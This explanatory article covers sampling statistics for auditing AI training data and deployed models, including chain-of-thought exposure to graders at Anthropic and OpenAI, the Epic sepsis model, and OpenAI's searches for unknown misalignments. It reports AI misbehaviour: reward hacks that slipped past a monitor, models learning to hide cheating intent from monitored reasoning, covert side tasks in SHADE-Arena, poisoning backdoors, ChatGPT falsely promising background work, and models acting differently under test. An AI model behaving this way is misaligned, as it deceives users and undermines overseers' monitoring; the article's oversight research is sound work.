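If 1% of labels are wrong, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one wrong label. This probability barely depends on the size of the dataset, so reviewers learn about as much from checking 300 labels in a dataset of a million as in one of 20,000.

A faulty example in the sample is useless if the reviewer takes it for a sound one. Let $s$ be the chance that the reviewer recognises the fault. Each draw then exposes it with probability $ps$, and the chance of finding it becomes

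$$1-(1-ps)^n$$

For a 95% chance, $(1-ps)^n$ must be 0.05, so $n = \ln 0.05 / \ln(1-ps)$. Since $\ln 0.05$ is about -3, and $\ln(1-ps)$ is close to $-ps$ when $ps$ is small, the team needs about $3/(ps)$ examples. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a 99% chance, the 3 becomes 4.6.

| Share of examples with the fault | Chance that 100 examples include one | Examples for a 95% chance, if the reviewer recognises every case | If the reviewer recognises one in five |
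|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.9% | 30 | 150 |
| 1% | 63% | 300 | 1,500 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 3,000 | 15,000 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 30,000 | 150,000 |

In Cecil and Freedman's study of medical chatbot answers, a single annotator found only 21% of the errors, so the last column is not especially pessimistic.

The rule also works in reverse, when a reviewer finds no errors. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons. If a complication has occurred in none of $n$ operations, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is $3/n$, provided $n$ is above 30. An expert who reads 300 labels and finds no error can therefore say the error rate is probably below 1%. In a dataset of 400,000 labels, that still allows for almost 4,000 wrong ones. If the expert recognises only half of all errors, the limit doubles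 to 2%. The same bound applies to a deployed model's outputs, but only if somebody can establish the right answers for them.

### What the reviewer can recognise

A team rarely knows $s$ but can estimate it by planting known faults among the examples. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes a test of this kind on an automatic monitor of the company's reinforcement learning data. The testers gave the monitor examples of reward hacks, which are ways of earning a reward without doing the task properly. It flagged about 90% of the hacks often enough that the company would have treated them as severe problems. In one hack it missed, a model stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it.

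An average of 90% would be a misleading value for $s$ in the formula, because the monitor is good at detecting most kinds of hack and poor at detecting a few. Where $s$ is close to zero, reading more examples barely helps. It also barely helps human reviewers find an error that their own guideline tells them to make.

Two reviewers should normally read different examples, which exposes the fault at a rate of $2ps$ per pair of examples. If both read the same example and make independent mistakes, the rate is $p(2s - s^2)$ per example, which is always lower. This loss is worthwhile when the team wants to measure how often its reviewers disagree.

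Finding one case may not be enough, because a reviewer who sees a single melanoma under a fingernail labeled "harmless" could reasonably take it for an isolated labeling mistake. For a 95% chance of seeing at least three such cases, the team needs about $6.3/(ps)$ examples, roughly twice as many as for one. Software faults are easier to confirm, because one clear case usually proves that the code is wrong.

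### Rewards that depended on the reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. Developers read it for signs that a model intends to cheat or deceive. Most developers try to keep the CoT away from the grader during reinforcement learning, because a model penalized for writing that it will cheat may learn to stop writing this and cheat anyway.

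In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. An episode is one attempt at a task and its reward. The error affected only graphical interface tasks, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

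A reviewer who read the exact input to the grader in 100 random episodes would have had a 99.98% chance ($1 - 0.92^{100}$) of seeing at least one case. Reading just 36 episodes would have given a 95% chance.

The company had found a different fault of the same type before. Anthropic reported in the system card for Opus 4.6, a document on the model's tests and training, that the reward had taken the reasoning into account in less than 0.01% of episodes. A sample of 100 episodes has at most about a 1% chance of including one with this fault, and a 95% chance requires about 30,000 episodes or more. Reading 30,000 episodes at one a minute would take 500 hours.

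*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that Anthropic should have changed how it develops models after the first error. Redwood is less concerned about harm to current models than about future ones, where a developer may rely on safety tests that a similar mistake has made unreliable without anyone noticing. It also praises Anthropic for disclosing the errors and notes that the company's risk assessment did not depend much on the models' reasoning being trustworthy.

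Redwood proposes an audit of 100 random samples, which it thinks would probably have caught the 8% fault, provided the auditor knew that graders are not supposed to see the reasoning. An auditor told only to look for wrong scores might read all 100 inputs, see the reasoning in eight of them and not recognize it as a fault. In the formula, $s$ would then be close to zero.

Redwood also estimates that a few hours of work should have been enough to notice the problem in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Later figures make this doubtful for Opus 4.6. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a review of Anthropic's August risk report, the blogger thezvi quotes new estimates of the share of episodes affected and describes them as lower bounds.

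| Model | Episodes with exposed reasoning | Chance that 100 random episodes include one | Episodes for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% | 99.5% | 58 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 93.5% | 110 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 75.6% | 213 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 23.7% | 1,109 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 18.1% | 1,497 |

If the rate for Opus 4.6 was close to 0.2%, an audit of 100 episodes would probably have found nothing. The new figure for Mythos Preview is lower than the 8% from April, perhaps because it includes only episodes that Anthropic used to update the model. These numbers are probably not final, since Anthropic admits that it found more sources of exposure after believing almost all of them were gone.

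According to a news item on Webull, a trading platform, Anthropic now aims to keep exposure below 0.1%. By the rule of three, a random audit could support such a claim only if it covered about 3,000 episodes and found no cases.

### Sampling each environment separately

These calculations all assume that the team draws episodes at random from the whole of training. But reasoning leaks wherever a piece of reward code has the bug, so the faults cluster in a few environments (sets of tasks that share a setup and a way of scoring).

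A team can use this through stratified sampling, which divides the data into groups (strata) and draws some examples from each. Suppose that training uses 500 environments, and that a small one, with 0.01% of all episodes, exposes the reasoning every time. A random sample of 1,000 episodes has about a 10% chance of including any episode from that environment. A sample of two episodes from each environment is the same size but is certain to include two that expose the reasoning.

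In general, let $p_h$ be the share of faulty episodes in environment $h$ and $n_h$ the number that the team reads there. The chance of finding the fault is

$$1-\prod_h (1-p_h s)^{n_h}$$

If the fault is equally common in every environment, stratifying gives the same result as the simple formula. But it is less likely than a random sample to catch a fault that is thinly spread through a very large environment. Suppose one environment supplies half of all episodes and 2% of its episodes are faulty. Reading two episodes from it would reveal the fault only 4% of the time, whereas a random sample of 1,000 episodes from all environments would almost certainly include a faulty one. A sensible compromise is to read a few episodes from every environment and use the remaining time to read a random sample of all episodes.

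A stratified sample overrepresents small environments, so the team also needs to correct for this before quoting an overall error rate. The team should multiply each environment's error rate by that environment's share of all episodes and add up the results.

Choosing the strata is the hard part. Anthropic reported that the earlier fault in Opus 4.6 occurred only where a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse, and mostly late in training. Two episodes would have been enough to find the fault if those requests had their own environment, but would probably have missed it if the requests were a small part of a larger one. Separate pieces of reward code are natural strata here, since the bug is in the code. Dividing the data by stage of training also helps, and Redwood Research suggests giving extra attention to the parts that influence the model most, such as the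 end of training. For human labels, the strata might be classes, annotators and versions of the guideline.

Auditors can also easily cluster a sample by accident. An auditor who reads ten episodes from each of ten environments is hardly more likely to find this kind of bug than one who reads a single episode from each. If 8% of equally large environments have the bug, the chance of finding it is $1-0.92^{10}$, or 57%, compared with 99.98% for 100 episodes drawn independently.

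### Testing the reward automatically

A team can test whether a reward depends on the model's reasoning without reading any examples. Redwood Research proposes taking random episodes, changing only the reasoning, and scoring both versions. If the reward changes, the reasoning must have reached the grader. A team can run this test on every environment before training starts, so rare environments are no harder to check than common ones. Redwood guesses that a reasonably reliable process for catching faulty environments would have taken about two person-weeks to build.

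The check is simplest when the grader is an ordinary program that always gives the same score to the same input, because a single difference then proves the fault. A language model used as a grader may give different scores to identical episodes, so the team has to look for a change larger than this normal variation. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of repeated scores for the same episode, and $\delta$ the average change that the altered reasoning causes. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a 95% chance of detecting the change takes about

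$$26\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

pairs of scores. If repeated scores vary by one point on a ten-point scale, 26 pairs are enough to detect an average change of one point. A change of a tenth of a point takes 2,600 pairs.

The alteration also has to be relevant to the grader's scoring. Rewording a sentence may leave the score unchanged even when the grader reads every word, while adding "I will fake the test results" is more likely to change it. A team could also put a unique string of characters into the reasoning and search for it in whatever the grader receives. Finding the string would show that the grader has access to the reasoning, even if the score never changed.

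Exposure alone does not prove that training put pressure on the reasoning. In the comments on *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, one reader argued that the error at Anthropic was harmless because the reward for a computer task depends on whether the model completed the task, not on its reasoning. Others replied that a reward model may well give a lower score to a stated intention to cheat, whatever the task. Anthropic partly supports the replies, reporting that reward models received the reasoning in some cases and that this would have had some influence on the reasoning.

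It is unclear how much influence the training error had. In SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of cases with long reasoning, compared with almost none for earlier models. In April, Anthropic did not know whether the error had contributed. thezvi reports that by August, Anthropic believed the error had substantially reduced how much the reasoning reveals, though it saw no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful. However, a comment on Redwood's post points out that stealth rates in SHADE-Arena did not change significantly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, although far fewer episodes were affected in the newer model.

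### OpenAI's scan of past training runs

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had found the same kind of error in its own models. It had built a system that detects when a grader can see a model's reasoning, and had run it on past training runs. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. The faulty grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training episodes, so a random sample of 200 of those episodes would have had a 95% chance of including an affected one. A scan, however, covers every run and is easy to repeat, and it may also prevent the error in future models.

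OpenAI concluded that the error had probably done little harm. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines the evidence, which Redwood saw in draft. OpenAI first compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not. The two kinds agreed with each other about as often as two graders that both lacked access but had slightly different instructions. OpenAI also tracked a score for how well a monitor can judge a model's behaviour from its reasoning. The score stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

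In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately let graders see the reasoning. Various amounts of this training did not noticeably change the measured properties of the reasoning. All but one of the experiments exposed more episodes to graders than the accident had for any released model.

Redwood mostly agrees with OpenAI. It says the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about releasing these models. A large effect would have shown up in the tests, but a weak one might not, and a weak effect could still matter over a very long training run. If seeing the reasoning shifts the score by one point in 1% of cases, the average change is 0.01 points. If repeated scores vary by one point, detecting that change would take about 260,000 pairs.

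Redwood's main worry is that the training suppressed a rare kind of statement. For example, if GPT-5.4 Thinking had mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader had lowered the reward only there, the model might have learned to stop mentioning it without any other change in its reasoning or any change in the monitoring score. Redwood considers such suppression unlikely and tentatively puts the chance at 3%. OpenAI's staff also thought the scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons.

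Such statements would be hard to find by reading, because they would occur in 0.1% of 1.5% of all episodes, or 15 in a million (Redwood's review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake). By the sampling formula, a random sample would need 200,000 episodes for a 95% chance of including one. Once the scan has identified the affected episodes, a sample from those alone would need only 3,000. An auditor would have to look at episodes from early in the affected training, before the model had learned to leave the statements out.

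Outsiders can't settle part of the dispute because OpenAI keeps the amount of reinforcement learning secret. Redwood also warns against focusing too much on this one error. Models may pick up uninformative reasoning from earlier models whose outputs they train on, and rewards for the final answer can affect the reasoning even when no grader sees it. Either could matter more than the small share of episodes that graders scored by mistake.

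### When the number of bad examples matters

Even a low rate of bad examples can be dangerous if a fixed number is enough to do damage. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 malicious documents could plant a hidden behaviour in a language model, almost regardless of how much other text it trained on. If 250 such documents were hidden among 10 million, a reviewer would need a random sample of about 120,000 to have a 95% chance of including at least one. If the collection grew to 100 million, the sample would need to be ten times as large.

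## Measuring a deployed model with few labels or none

Once a model is in use, its owner collects thousands of inputs and outputs but rarely learns the right answers. Monitoring methods that need only the inputs and outputs are cheap to run and can flag problems quickly, but they miss errors that the model learned from its labels. To measure those errors, someone has to establish the right answer for at least a few hundred cases.

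### Three signals that need no labels

The simplest check is whether the inputs have changed. A hospital can train a small classifier to tell last year's patients from this month's. If the classifier does better than guessing on patients it has not seen before, the two groups differ in some way. But the difference may not affect the deployed model's accuracy, for example if a new scanner makes every image slightly brighter.

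A team can also estimate accuracy from the model's confidence. Suppose a model gives its chosen answer a probability of 90% in half the cases and 70% in the rest. If those probabilities are accurate, the model should be right about 80% of the time, and a fall in its average confidence would suggest a fall in accuracy. But models are often overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, which is when the team most needs a good estimate.

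Another signal is disagreement between models. Several models trained on the same data tend to agree on familiar inputs, because the training examples largely determine the answer. They are more likely to differ on unfamiliar inputs, so rising disagreement is a warning that the deployed model may be making predictions its training data doesn't support.

In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) built a monitor called D3M based on disagreement. Training several large networks takes a lot of computation, so they train one network whose last layer is a probability distribution instead of a fixed set of numbers. Sampling from this layer repeatedly gives many slightly different sets of answers. The deployed model's answer comes from the average.

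Next comes calibration. The program draws many batches of, say, 50 inputs from held-out data of the same kind as the training data. For each batch it samples a number of alternative sets of answers, counts how often each set differs from the model's own answers, and keeps the highest rate:

$$\phi = \frac{\max(D_1, D_2, \ldots, D_K)}{m}$$

Here $m$ is the batch size, $K$ is the number of alternative sets, and $D_1, \dots, D_K$ are the numbers of inputs on which each set differs from the model's own answers. The values of $\phi$ from all the batches show how much disagreement is normal.

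After release, the program computes $\phi$ for each batch of new inputs and raises an alarm if $\phi$ is higher than, for example, 90% of the calibration values. If that limit is 0.30, a batch of 50 patients sets off the alarm when one alternative set differs on 18 answers (18/50 = 0.36). About one batch in ten will set off the alarm even if nothing has changed.

Nguyen and colleagues prove two guarantees for an idealised version of D3M with two classes. If the change in inputs is harmless by their definition, the false alarm rate stays close to the chosen level. If the highest possible disagreement is greater on the new inputs than on the old ones, the monitor will very probably detect this, given enough data. The idealised version searches through every model that fits the training data well, whereas D3M only samples some alternatives, so the guarantees don't strictly apply to the program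 a hospital would run. A harmful change may also leave the highest disagreement no greater than before, and in that case the monitor provably fails however much new data it has. Good training makes this less likely.

The researchers tested D3M on three datasets where models were known to do worse on the new inputs. Two, heart disease records and tissue slides, contain data from different hospitals. The third, CIFAR-10.1, is a newer set of images made to resemble CIFAR-10. The table shows how often each method raised an alarm when given 50 new inputs and an allowed false-alarm rate of 10%.

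| Method | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that tells old inputs from new | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Comparison of the model's outputs (BBSD) | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| Detectron, an earlier disagreement method | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

On CIFAR-10.1, the classifier's alarm rate was below its allowed false-alarm rate. The new pictures look much like the old ones, but models do worse on them. Detectron beat D3M on two of the three datasets, but it needs the original training data, which may be unavailable where privacy rules restrict access to patient records, and it has to train further models during monitoring. D3M's results also varied a lot. Its 69% on heart disease is the mean of ten runs with a standard deviation of 33 points. With ten inputs, D3M detected the problem 38% of the time on heart disease and 89% on tissue slides.

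Nguyen and colleagues used hospital records to test D3M on a harmless change. They trained a model on data from before 2018 to predict whether patients would die within 14 days. Its performance barely fell in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. They then trained a model only on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with a growing share of patients outside that range. Performance dropped clearly, and all the methods detected it. An alarm from D3M doesn't show how far accuracy has fallen, so somebody still has to check some cases.

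### Errors that leave no trace in the outputs

Suppose a model classifies patients as having high blood pressure if their reading is 140 or more, and doctors then lower the limit to 130. If 150 of 1,000 patients have readings between the two limits, the model's accuracy falls from 100% to 85%. The readings, the model's answers, its confidence and its disagreement with similar models do not change, so any statistic computed from these alone also stays the same. Nguyen and colleagues explicitly assume that the correct answer for a given input is the same before and after release, which rules out this kind of change.

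If the model learned a wrong label from the start, there is no change to detect. The model that classifies melanomas under fingernails as harmless made the same mistake on the held-out photographs used for calibration, so its behaviour after release looks normal. Its confidence is high because its training labels were consistent. Other models trained on those labels would give the same answer, as in the RVL-CDIP audit.

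### Rules that outputs must satisfy

Experts can contribute knowledge that the labels lack without labelling any cases. In *Data Management for ML-based Analytics and Beyond*, Kang, Guibas and colleagues describe model assertions, which are short programs that check a model's outputs against a rule. An assertion returns zero if the outputs pass and a higher number, such as a count of violations, if they don't. An assertion for a self-driving car might count the cars that the model places more than ten metres in the air. All of the researchers' examples take fewer than ten lines of code.

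Some rules check a model's outputs against each other. If a detector finds a car in one video frame and again two frames later, it should also find the car in the frame between. A heart rhythm disorder rarely stops and restarts within 30 seconds, so a model that reports this is probably wrong. An Uber self-driving car's software switched several times between classifying a pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else before the car struck and killed her. A rule that a tracked object must keep its class would flag such switching.

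Kang and colleagues also wrote a rule that a translation should not contain the same word twice in a row, and 6.4% of a test set broke it. That figure isn't an error rate, because some correct sentences repeat a word and most bad translations don't. Flagged cases can still be useful for retraining. In an experiment on detecting objects in video, using assertions to help choose which examples to label achieved the same accuracy with up to 40% fewer labels than the usual selection methods.

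An assertion can catch an error that the model learned from its labels, but only if somebody has thought of the right rule. A dermatologist who knows about melanomas under nails could write a rule that sends every dark patch under a nail to a specialist, whatever the model's answer. If nobody on the team knows about these melanomas, no rule will flag the model's answer when it labels one "harmless".

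### Expert labels on a random sample

The most direct way to measure a deployed model is to have experts label a random sample of its production traffic. Complaints and flagged outputs can't replace this sample because they overrepresent faults that users already recognise or programs already detect. The experts also need enough information to find the right answer. They may lack it because of the selective labels problem, for example when patients were sent home without a scan based on a model's output.

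Suppose a company wants to know how often its chatbot gives unsafe advice about medicines. A language model used as a grader flags 4.0% of last month's 100,000 transcripts. Experts read 500 random transcripts and find unsafe advice in 30 (6.0%), while the grader flags 19 of the same 500 (3.8%). The grader's rate on the sample is 2.2 percentage points too low.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this difference to correct the grader's average over all the transcripts:

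$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(y_j - f_j\right)$$

Here $f$ is the grader's verdict (1 for unsafe and 0 for safe), $y$ is the experts' verdict, $N$ is the total number of transcripts and $n$ is the number in the sample. The estimate is $4.0 + (6.0 - 3.8)$, or 6.2%. Even a badly biased grader does not bias the estimate, because the second term removes its average error.

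How precise the estimate is depends on how often the grader and the experts disagree about individual transcripts. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the variance for yes-or-no labels, which in simpler notation is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{p(1-p)}{N} + \frac{d - b^2}{n}$$

where $p$ is the share that the grader flags, $d$ is the share of transcripts on which it and the experts disagree, and $b$ is the average difference between them. Suppose that 17 of the grader's 19 flags in the sample are right. The experts then found 13 cases that it missed, which makes 15 disagreements, so $d$ is 0.03 and $b$ is 0.022. The first term is tiny because $N$ is large. The second gives a standard error of 0.77 percentage points, compared with $\sqrt{0.06 \times 0.94/500}$, or 1.06 points, for the 500 expert labels alone.

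A different grader could flag 19 transcripts in the sample and be right about only five. The estimate would still be 6.2%, but there would be 39 disagreements.

| Method | Disagreements in the sample | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader alone | | 4.0% | 3.9% to 4.1% |
| Experts alone | | 6.0% | 3.9% to 8.1% |
| PPI with the better grader | 15 | 6.2% | 4.7% to 7.7% |
| PPI with the worse grader | 39 | 6.2% | 3.8% to 8.6% |

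The 500 expert labels combined with the better grader are about as useful as 950 expert labels alone. The company would have done better using only the expert labels than combining them with the worse grader.

A later version of the method avoids this loss by multiplying every grader verdict in the formula by a weight $\lambda$. A weight of zero uses only the expert labels, and a weight of one gives the formula above. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, and a well-chosen weight makes it at least as precise as the human labels alone. The best weight here is about 0.87 for the better grader and 0.21 for the worse one.

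The table's first row is the most misleading because its interval is very narrow and far from the truth. More transcripts would narrow the interval further without moving it closer. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns researchers never to run statistical tests on a language model's raw scores, even when the model agrees well with people. In the paper's simulations, the risk of a false finding was often highest when agreement was "almost perfect" by common measures. This is probably because even a small bias looks statistically significant when a grader has little random noise.

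Arawjo's rule of thumb is to use a grader if the squared correlation between its scores and human scores is at least 0.4, and to reject it if the figure is below 0.2. The two graders in the example have squared correlations of 0.49 and 0.03. At 0.4, each expert label counts for up to $1/(1-0.4)$, or about 1.7, labels. His software requires at least 15 human labels to compute a result. A company looking for a fault that occurs in 6% of transcripts needs many more, since 15 random transcripts have a 40% chance of containing no case.

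PPI treats the experts' labels as the truth, so the estimate leaves out any fault they overlook. The 2.2-point correction applies only to the month and chatbot the sample came from. The company needs a new sample after any update to the chatbot or the grader. The standard formulas also assume that earlier findings did not influence which transcripts the experts read. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) lists newer versions for teams that use earlier findings to choose their next cases.

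### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs fast treatment. Epic Systems, a large vendor of medical record software, released a model in 2018 that gives every hospital patient a sepsis risk score, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model's scores from 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. The study combined two definitions of sepsis. One was the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The other required a diagnosis code together with two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction, all within six hours.

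By this standard, 2,552 patients had sepsis and the model's AUC was 0.63. It raised alerts for 18% of all patients but missed 1,709 of those with sepsis (67%). About one alert in eight was correct. Of the 843 patients with sepsis that it flagged, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, so the model would have added little to what doctors already knew.

The labels explain much of the gap between the two results. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had used billing codes to identify sepsis cases and had dated their onset to when a clinician intervened. This is a proxy label, and a model can match it by detecting that a doctor suspects sepsis. A later study of 77,000 patients, described in the university's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), found evidence of this. The AUC was 0.87 with scores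 from the whole stay, 0.62 with scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 with scores from before anyone ordered a blood culture.

According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic disputed the 2021 findings and argued that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses better. A higher threshold would reduce false alerts but miss more patients, and it wouldn't change the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, accepted that Epic's analysis was right by Epic's own definition of sepsis. Other hospitals' results are closer to Michigan's than to Epic's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies and found an AUC of 0.65.

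Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adapt to their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits at four health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. When they counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, its AUC was still at least 0.80 at every health system. The new model is clearly better, but as of August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original, while 95 were using the new one.

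Hospitals can't rely on one another's score thresholds for the new version, which caught 60% of sepsis cases at a threshold of 14 at one health system and 37 at another. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The study counts a patient as having sepsis only if doctors eventually ordered cultures and gave antibiotics, so its missed cases don't include patients whose sepsis nobody treated.

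The result also depends on what counts as one prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston that had not adapted the new version to their patients. They first used one score per stay, the highest in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest of the whole stay. This gave an AUC of 0.86. When they checked every hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly figures are a better guide to what doctors and nurses would experience, because staff have to respond to alerts as they come, without knowing which patients will develop sepsis.

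### What the US regulator has asked for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has asked developers and hospitals how they monitor medical AI after release. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) notes that many devices are evaluated mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, and that these methods are not designed to predict how a device will behave as patients, equipment and clinical practice change. It describes continuous monitoring as increasingly relevant to safety.

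The request is not a rule, and the FDA states that it is neither draft nor final guidance. But its questions indicate what the agency considers important. They cover which measures developers track, what triggers a closer investigation, how developers respond when performance falls, and how they balance expert review against automated monitoring. Comments were due by 1 December 2025. *AI as health care*, a report by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists new frameworks for evaluating devices in real use among the FDA's priorities for 2026. These frameworks had not appeared when the firm wrote the report.

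## Searching production traffic for unknown failures

A team can measure the rate of a failure only after somebody has thought of it and defined what counts as a case. If experts read 500 of a chatbot's transcripts for unsafe advice about medicines, the company can estimate how often the chatbot gives such advice, but it won't learn from those labels that the chatbot also promises to work on tasks overnight and then does nothing. In 2026, OpenAI published two methods for finding failures that nobody has defined yet. In both, language models do most of the reading.

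### Conversations in which the user's mood worsens

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a search of past ChatGPT conversations that starts from users' reactions. A language model, called the judge, looks for conversations in which the user grows more upset, discouraged or annoyed. It then checks, without a predefined list of faults, whether ChatGPT did anything that might explain the change, and writes a diagnosis with quotations as evidence. Models then group similar diagnoses into recurring faults.

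One user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data, but the request could have meant either a few cells or whole rows. ChatGPT didn't ask which the user meant or suggest a backup. It wrote code that deleted whole rows, and the user reported that all their data was gone. A grader that saw only the request and the code might have passed the response, because the mistake became clear only from the user's next message. In another conversation, ChatGPT kept saying it would finish some work in the background, and the user waited for hours before it said it couldn't do the work.

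Conversations with a worsening mood were about twice as likely as others to break the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. That makes mood a useful but fairly weak clue. If a share $w$ of all conversations show a worsening mood, and those are twice as likely to contain a violation, they account for

$$\frac{2w}{1+w}$$

of the conversations with violations. With $w$ at 10%, this is 18%, so more than four in five of these conversations would lie outside the search.

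Some of the failures were also found by luck. In one case, ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card, which looked like a romance scam. The judge model flagged the conversation only because the message described the sender's distress, and it mistook this for the user's dissatisfaction with the conversation. Users are often content when a response flatters them or harms a third party, so this search would probably have done badly on the sycophantic GPT-4o.

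### How the judges compare with experts

To test the judges, OpenAI collected harmless and problematic conversations from production traffic and from deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Human experts labelled how serious each problem was, and the judges scored severity from 0 to 7. GPT-5's scores matched the experts' labels best, followed by those of the older models o3 and o1. The models ranked in the same order on F1, which is high only if a judge finds most of the real problems and raises few false alarms.

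The test set contained a larger share of problems than real traffic does, which makes any judge look more precise than it will be in use. Suppose a judge catches 90% of bad conversations and wrongly flags 2% of good ones. If 30% of the test conversations are bad, 95% of its flags are right. If only 1% of real conversations are bad, 31% of its flags are right, and an expert who reads them will mostly see false alarms.

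Sheahan also checked whether the grouped diagnoses made sense. They reproduced several known differences between models, such as GPT-5's cooler tone compared with GPT-4o and GPT-5.1's better instruction following. This is good evidence that the judges respond to real behaviour, but weaker evidence that the method finds unknown faults, because users had already noticed these differences and OpenAI had found them in its own tests.

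Experts are most useful here after the grouping, when they can read a few conversations from each group and decide whether the diagnosis is right. Some conversations need specialist knowledge to judge. In one, ChatGPT relied on outdated sources and insisted there had been no earthquake nearby, but the user had felt a strong one and objected. A patient who gets a wrong drug dose may have no reason to object, so experts should also read a random sample of conversations in which the user's mood stayed the same.

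### Users who do not react

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) estimated how often users show that something has gone wrong. The data came from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats. A language model reviewed a sample of 100,000 English conversations and marked 63% as containing a failure. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign of a problem.

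The 79% figure is high partly because in 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message and had no chance to react to the answer. In longer conversations, 50% of failures showed no sign, which is a better guide to what a search based on users' mood could miss. Even some of those failures may be found by a model that looks for subtle changes in tone.

The labels are also uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 assigned them, and Potts and Sudhof checked them against GPT-5.4's labels rather than expert labels. The two models' labels for whether and how a conversation had failed agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 when both models worked from the same short summary of signals in the conversation. When the models worked from the conversations themselves, kappa was 0.62. Potts and Sudhof had tried reading transcripts themselves and found that judging one properly could take extensive research.

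The study found that visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where many users can tell that the code doesn't work and complain about it. Potts and Sudhof suggest worrying more about subjects in which users rarely complain. A team could follow this advice by randomly sampling more conversations from those subjects for its experts to review.

### Rehearsing a release on real conversations

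The mood search can find a fault only after users have encountered it. Deployment simulation, which OpenAI announced in June 2026, looks for faults before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the procedure.

Suppose OpenAI has recent conversations between users and GPT-5.2 and wants to know how GPT-5.4 will behave. A program picks a random user message and keeps the conversation through that message. It discards the rest, because the user's later messages responded to GPT-5.2's reply. GPT-5.4 then writes the next reply.

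An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on OpenAI's list. The team adds any that matter and writes a grader, a set of instructions for a language model, for each one. It then stops changing the graders and uses them to count how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs in the simulated replies. That rate is the forecast, and after release the same graders measure the rate in real traffic.

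Real conversations are also harder for a model to recognize as tests, so it is less likely to behave better than usual. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether a conversation was a test, it classified as tests 5.4% of real traffic, 5.1% of simulated traffic, and at least 98.9% of the cases in every group of ordinary tests.

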